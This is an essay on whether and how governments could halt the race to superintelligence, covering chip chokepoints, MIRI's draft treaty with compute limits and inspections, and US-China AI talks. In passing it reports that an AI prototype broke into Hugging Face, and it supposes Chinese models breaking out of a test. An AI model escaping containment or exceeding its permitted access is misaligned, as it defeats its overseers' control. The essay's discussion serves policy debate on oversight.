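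This is a good reply to people who think the race is worth winning because superintelligence would be decisive. It is less convincing about how to stop the race. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but in 2026 the same companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train their next models. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was also working alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

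Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published another model in 2026 for RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. According to Roussel and colleagues, it covers both prisoner's dilemmas and problems of trust. It also includes the returns that states get from AI before anyone wins, and their beliefs about the costs and about when human-level AI will arrive. Those returns make stopping expensive immediately, because a government that halts frontier work gives up revenue and tax receipts this year to avoid a danger it may think is ten years away.

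### Who controls the chips

A group of countries that stopped AI development would not have to trust other countries to stop too if it could keep them from getting advanced AI chips. The supply chain for these chips runs through a few stages, each dominated by one or two countries. The shares below are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

| Stage | Main country | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
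| Light-sensitive chemicals for the printing | Japan | About 90% |
| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | About 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | About 80% |
| Designing AI chips | United States (Nvidia, Google and others) | More than 80% |

The United States has used these chokepoints against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines. America's nine-to-one advantage in compute suggests the controls have had some effect, although American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones.

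The controls have not stopped China. Chinese companies have smuggled chips and rented others in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department tried to restrict this renting on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build up its own industry. Members of any coalition would also have companies that, like Nvidia, wanted to keep selling.

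Chinese chips are also improving. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares how quickly chips can move data in and out of memory, which limits how well they run large models. Nvidia's B200 moves data almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Between 2017 and 2025, Chinese chips improved by about 24% a year and non-Chinese chips by about 13%. At those average rates the gap would close in about seven years, though Epoch AI thinks it could close with the next generation of chips if China keeps improving at this pace. Export controls on high-bandwidth memory make that harder.

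Chokepoints therefore give a coalition without China a way to slow China down, probably for years, but not to stop it. They would work much better for a coalition that included both China and the United States. No other country has an AI industry close to theirs, and any that tried to build one would struggle without the suppliers in the table. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. Controlling the supply of chips could make catching up take considerably longer.

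### A treaty led by the United States and China

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is based on this fact. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would set the detailed limits. The halt could last for decades.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

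Governments would start verification by finding the chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, satellite images, short-notice inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then work inside the monitored data centres, checking whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. The United States and China would each verify separately, so neither would have to rely on the other or on an international agency.

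Other countries that joined the coalition would receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chip supplies, and the coalition would disrupt any superintelligence project that continued despite these measures.

Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough. If the world has 20 million chips, inspectors who found 99.9% of them would still miss 20,000. A secret project could do 10²⁶ FLOP in six months, 100 times the upper limit, with about 6,300 chips, or 0.03% of the total. With cooling, those chips would need around nine megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories use.

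Missing chips are less dangerous than they sound. Some companies had already trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 without producing superintelligence. The missing chips would probably belong to many owners, and a hidden project would have far less compute for experiments than today's companies do. Verification is good enough if it keeps hidden projects small and slow and catches them before they get far, even if some cheating remains possible.

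As methods improve, a model trained at the limit in 2030 could be much more capable than one trained at the limit today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. They would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, but research is harder to monitor than chips because inspectors can't see an idea that a researcher has told nobody about. Biologists kept to their pause on recombinant DNA for seven months. Under MIRI's draft, AI researchers would need to hold back for perhaps 30 years.

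The draft also has serious drawbacks for the United States. Scher and colleagues admit that it gives up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, hurts companies and financial markets, and sacrifices some of AI's benefits. They think these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of extinction. A government that put the chance at 1% might disagree, and the draft depends on convincing two such governments at the same time.

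### Starting without the superpowers

Some campaigners want middle powers such as Britain, Japan and the countries of the European Union to act without waiting for the United States and China. They would ban superintelligence at home and agree to restrict trade with any country that kept trying to build it. Each country that joined would make the restrictions more painful, until even the superpowers preferred to negotiate.

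The middle powers that would matter most are the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If these four stopped supplying equipment, processors, memory and chemicals, American companies would soon run short of new chips. The effect would resemble a complete freeze on construction, which would slow AI progress without stopping it.

Those four seem unlikely to agree, because the plan asks them to threaten their main protector, the United States, over a danger that its president calls a hoax. Japan and South Korea host American troops, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Washington could also shut off part of the supply itself, because ASML needs light sources from its factory in San Diego.

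China can retaliate as well. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner. China blocked exports of the company's chips, many of which pass through Chinese factories, and carmakers around the world warned they might have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts, and an embargo on AI chips would involve far more money.

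An embargo could also help China. China makes some of its own AI chips, while American companies depend heavily on TSMC, so cutting off both countries equally would shrink the American lead. The four suppliers could offset this by refusing to service the foreign machines in Chinese factories, but that would bring more retaliation.

Middle powers have more realistic options. They could agree in advance on how to track chips and train inspectors, so that a treaty would be ready if the United States and China wanted one. They could also make a conditional pledge to impose restrictions, so that none of them would have to face a superpower alone. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, asks whether the rest of the world will have a say if the two leaders set the pace of AI. A few countries have some influence because they supply the parts, but not enough to veto the leaders' decisions.

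### What China has said

China reacted badly to September's calls for pacing. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and vicious competition, and said all parties should work together on AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

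Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it frontier compute. Amodei's answer seems to be that democracies must slow down from a position of strength. To Beijing, a pause that keeps the United States ahead looks like a way to lock in the result of the race.

China's hostility to this proposal is weak evidence of how it would respond to a fairer one. MIRI's draft would give China an equal place on the council and end the American lead, and no American government has offered anything like it. Chinese officials have shown some concern about safety. For example, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks.

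Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September and set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dialogue may not be about superintelligence in the usual sense. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI is always under human control, Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports. Before the meeting, Trump had said that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Four days after the meeting, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

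Bessent said in November that the two sides also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had urged cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

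Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump said both countries wanted "moderate regulations", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. That seems to rule out a halt, given how much of the American stock market depends on AI.

The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the levels of agreement that Amodei thinks are possible, from easiest to hardest. Countries could begin by banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They might then test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and eventually limit how fast AI can improve itself. The two governments have roughly reached the first level, with a spoken understanding about weapons, and have promised to exchange information on the next.

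The incident channel may be the most useful result, even though it doesn't slow AI development. Each government now has a way to learn about the other's accidents. If Chinese models broke out of a test and Beijing told Washington, both would have better evidence that losing control is possible, and a better idea of whether the other was worried.

### Surveillance and the risk of war

Enforcing a worldwide halt would not, for now, require governments to watch everyone's computers, though critics object that it would. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is far above what almost any household owns, so inspectors would spend their time in a few thousand buildings.

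The objection becomes stronger as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, then after seven years, matching a training run at today's limit would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A home computer performing a hundred trillion operations a second could do that in under two months. If a treaty left research free, its members would eventually have to monitor home computers or abandon the limit. The ban on research is meant to avoid this choice, but it brings a different kind of surveillance, in which officials question scientists and stop them from publishing.

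There is a precedent for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the country has remained a democracy. AI research involves many more people, however, and much of it has harmless uses. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement could help authoritarian governments, though they think it would help them less than unrestricted AI would. A government could misuse a register of every large computer and every leading researcher, so independent courts would need to supervise the inspectors.

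The risk of war is the more serious objection. Governments enforcing a treaty that calls for disrupting forbidden projects "if needed" may eventually have to bomb one, and they can be wrong about what they are bombing. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq didn't have. Force may also fail to end the dispute. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran in 2026.

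Katzke and Futerman reply that racing could also cause a war, if a country attacked to stop its rival from winning. Inspectors would make such an attack less likely, since a government that could see inside its rival's data centres would have less reason to assume the worst. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and both sides know it. If it is decades away or impossible, a treaty backed by airstrikes would add a risk of war while removing very little other risk.

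Enforcement also depends on who breaks the treaty. The United States and China together could probably stop a small country with sanctions and a chip embargo. They could not safely bomb each other's data centres, so an agreement between them would last only while both governments wanted it to. If one resumed frontier work, the other would be more likely to do the same than to start a nuclear war. The treaty on medium-range missiles ended in much the same way in 2019, when the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew.
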